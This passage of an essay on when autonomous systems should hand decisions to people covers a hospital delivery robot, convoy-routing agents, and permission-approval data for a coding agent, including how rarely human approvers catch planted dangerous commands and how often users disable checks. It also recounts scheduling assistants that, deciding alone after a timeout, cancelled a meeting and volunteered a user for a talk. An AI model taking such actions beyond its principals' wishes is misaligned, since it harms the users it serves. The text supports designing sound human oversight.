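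Adding detail to a handover message can cancel the benefit of giving a reason. Wright and colleagues compared three versions of a message from RoboLeader, a software agent that suggests route changes for a convoy. The shortest only recommended a route change. The next added the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and people who received it accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The longest also gave the age of the report, such as one hour, and the improvement disappeared. The reviewers think that people did not know what to make of the time, since fog may or may not lift within an hour.

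A time is still worth including if the robot also works out what the time implies. "Spill reported an hour ago" leaves the operator to guess whether anyone has mopped the floor. If the robot adds that cleaners mop up about half of all spills within an hour, the operator can estimate how likely the spill is to still be there.

Wright and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people also had information on the alternative route. The reasons brought no general benefit and seemed to make things worse for people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. So an operator who already knows both routes may need less explanation than one who has just started a shift. The evidence for giving reasons is fairly good, but the evidence for stating uncertainty comes mainly from Mercado and colleagues' experiment. I would still include the uncertainty in a handover message, because it is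 usually why the robot hands over the decision.

### Operators who only watch, and operators who always agree

A person who has had nothing to do for hours may be badly prepared to take over. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an earlier RoboLeader study in which people tended to accept the agent's suggestions uncritically when it did most of the work. The operator of the test car in Tempe was looking at her phone. Bhaskara warns that supervisors may also lose track of the situation and that their own skills may decline.

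Asking more often would keep the operator busy, but the operator could easily get into the habit of answering "drive on" without looking. That answer is usually right, because about two thirds of the delivery robot's first spill reports are false alarms. But giving it every time loses an average of 36 minutes per call, compared with 10 for taking the detour without asking.

Programming agents provide recent evidence of this habit. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. Most of these actions are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users approve without reading. To test whether people read the requests, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17%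 early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. Anthropic published these figures to support making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, and people may be more careful with their own files. But the gap between the testers and the check is so large that asking a person to approve every step looks like a weak safeguard.

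Frequent permission requests also lead people to switch them off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks disabled.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents to them. Some of these rejections probably reflect a change of mind and not a fault in the plan, but they show that people do not approve everything. Users can judge better than the program whether a plan is what they want. The delivery robot should likewise ask the hospital's staff about priorities and unusual situations, and leave routine checks to its own detectors.

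Agents already hand some decisions to people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 completed Claude Code turns. The most common reason Claude Code stopped, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. It stopped to collect diagnostic information or test results in 21% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to obtain missing passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and this rate rose faster with complexity than the rate at which users interrupted it.

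This suggests that the agent can detect to some extent when it needs help, although a language model did the classifying. As Anthropic acknowledges, it doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments. To find out, someone would have to check how often the answers changed what the agent did, and how often it went ahead when it should have asked.

The same data are somewhat reassuring about people who only watch. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though harder tasks may also explain some of the extra interruptions. Code is also unusually easy to check because one can run it, whereas a hospital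 operator watching thirty robots cannot rerun a delivery to see whether it was safe.

A hospital can measure its operators' attention the same way the paid testers were measured. It can occasionally send an operator a message with an old photograph of a real spill, while the robot stays parked whatever the operator answers. If operators start to miss these spills, the robots are sending messages too often or the messages are too hard to read.

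### What the system does while it waits

Scerri and colleagues saw in their own office how badly a simple handover can go. In 2000, about ten people in their research group used software assistants that rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch. The assistants learned from past choices when to ask their user to decide. At first, once an assistant had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, even while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room.

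The researchers then added a five-minute time limit, after which the assistant made the decision itself. This returned the decision to a program that had asked its user because it was likely to get the decision wrong. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly meeting because its user had not answered in time. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

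Their remedy was to plan the whole sequence in advance. A transfer-of-control strategy is a list of who gets the decision, for how long, and what the system does to buy time in between. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide and then the agent does. The letter D stands for an action that reduces the cost of waiting, such as postponing the meeting, so HDA means ask, postpone, then decide. To compare strategies, they calculate

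expected value = ∫ *P*(*t*) × [*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*,

where *P*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever is in charge at that time, and *W*(*t*) is the cost of having waited until then. The integral adds up the value of an answer at each possible moment, weighted by how likely it is to come then.

For a small meeting whose user was in the office, deciding alone scored 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277, and asking with a time limit scored 41.9. Also postponing the meeting raised this last score only to 42.05, and it made the result worse when the user was away from the department. The researchers chose the penalties used to calculate these scores, so the exact values mean little, but waiting indefinitely did far worse than the alternatives in every case they list. In simulations with randomly chosen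 decision-makers, the best strategy in 70% of cases was to pass control more than once.

After the assistants started planning this way, they repeated none of the serious mistakes. Their remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. The researchers are reporting on a system they built and used themselves, but their account covers months of daily use and nearly 700 meetings.

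The delivery robot can use a simple version: ask, wait 4 minutes, then take the detour. If the operator doesn't answer, the trip costs 4 + 10 = 14 minutes. With an operator who answers 80% of the time, the average is

0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10 minutes,

exactly the cost of taking the detour at once. If operators miss more than one call in five, the robot should not call them about spills at all.

Asking earlier helps more than waiting longer. Suppose another robot has passed on the spill report, so this one can ask while still three minutes from the corridor. Three of the 4 minutes then add no delay, and the total falls from 9 minutes to 6. Even with the poor message, it falls from 12.6 to 9.6, slightly better than the detour. But some early questions turn out to be unnecessary, because the robot gets a new task or somebody mops the floor, and these make the operator less attentive.

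The robot needs a fallback state, one it can enter by itself and stay in safely until someone decides. Parking by the lift works, but stopping in the corridor could block a patient's bed. The robot should also tell the ward that the medicines may be late, so a nurse can fetch anything urgent. For a programming agent, the fallback might be to leave the live database alone and carry on with work it can undo.

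A fallback has to be safe even if the system's beliefs are wrong. Pulling over was meant to be the safe response for the Cruise car, but the car dragged a pedestrian while doing so because it had misjudged where the impact was. Designers should therefore test a fallback against the false beliefs most likely to trigger it.

Sometimes a program has no time to ask a person. The system in Tempe sounded its alert too late for any driver to react. A program in that position has to follow a rule that people chose beforehand, such as braking as hard as it can.

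In other cases the robot has time to ask, but waiting is dangerous wherever it parks, as when it is carrying a drug that a patient needs within minutes. The hospital has to settle this before the trip starts, by deciding how much risk of a spill it will accept for an urgent drug or by having a person carry it.
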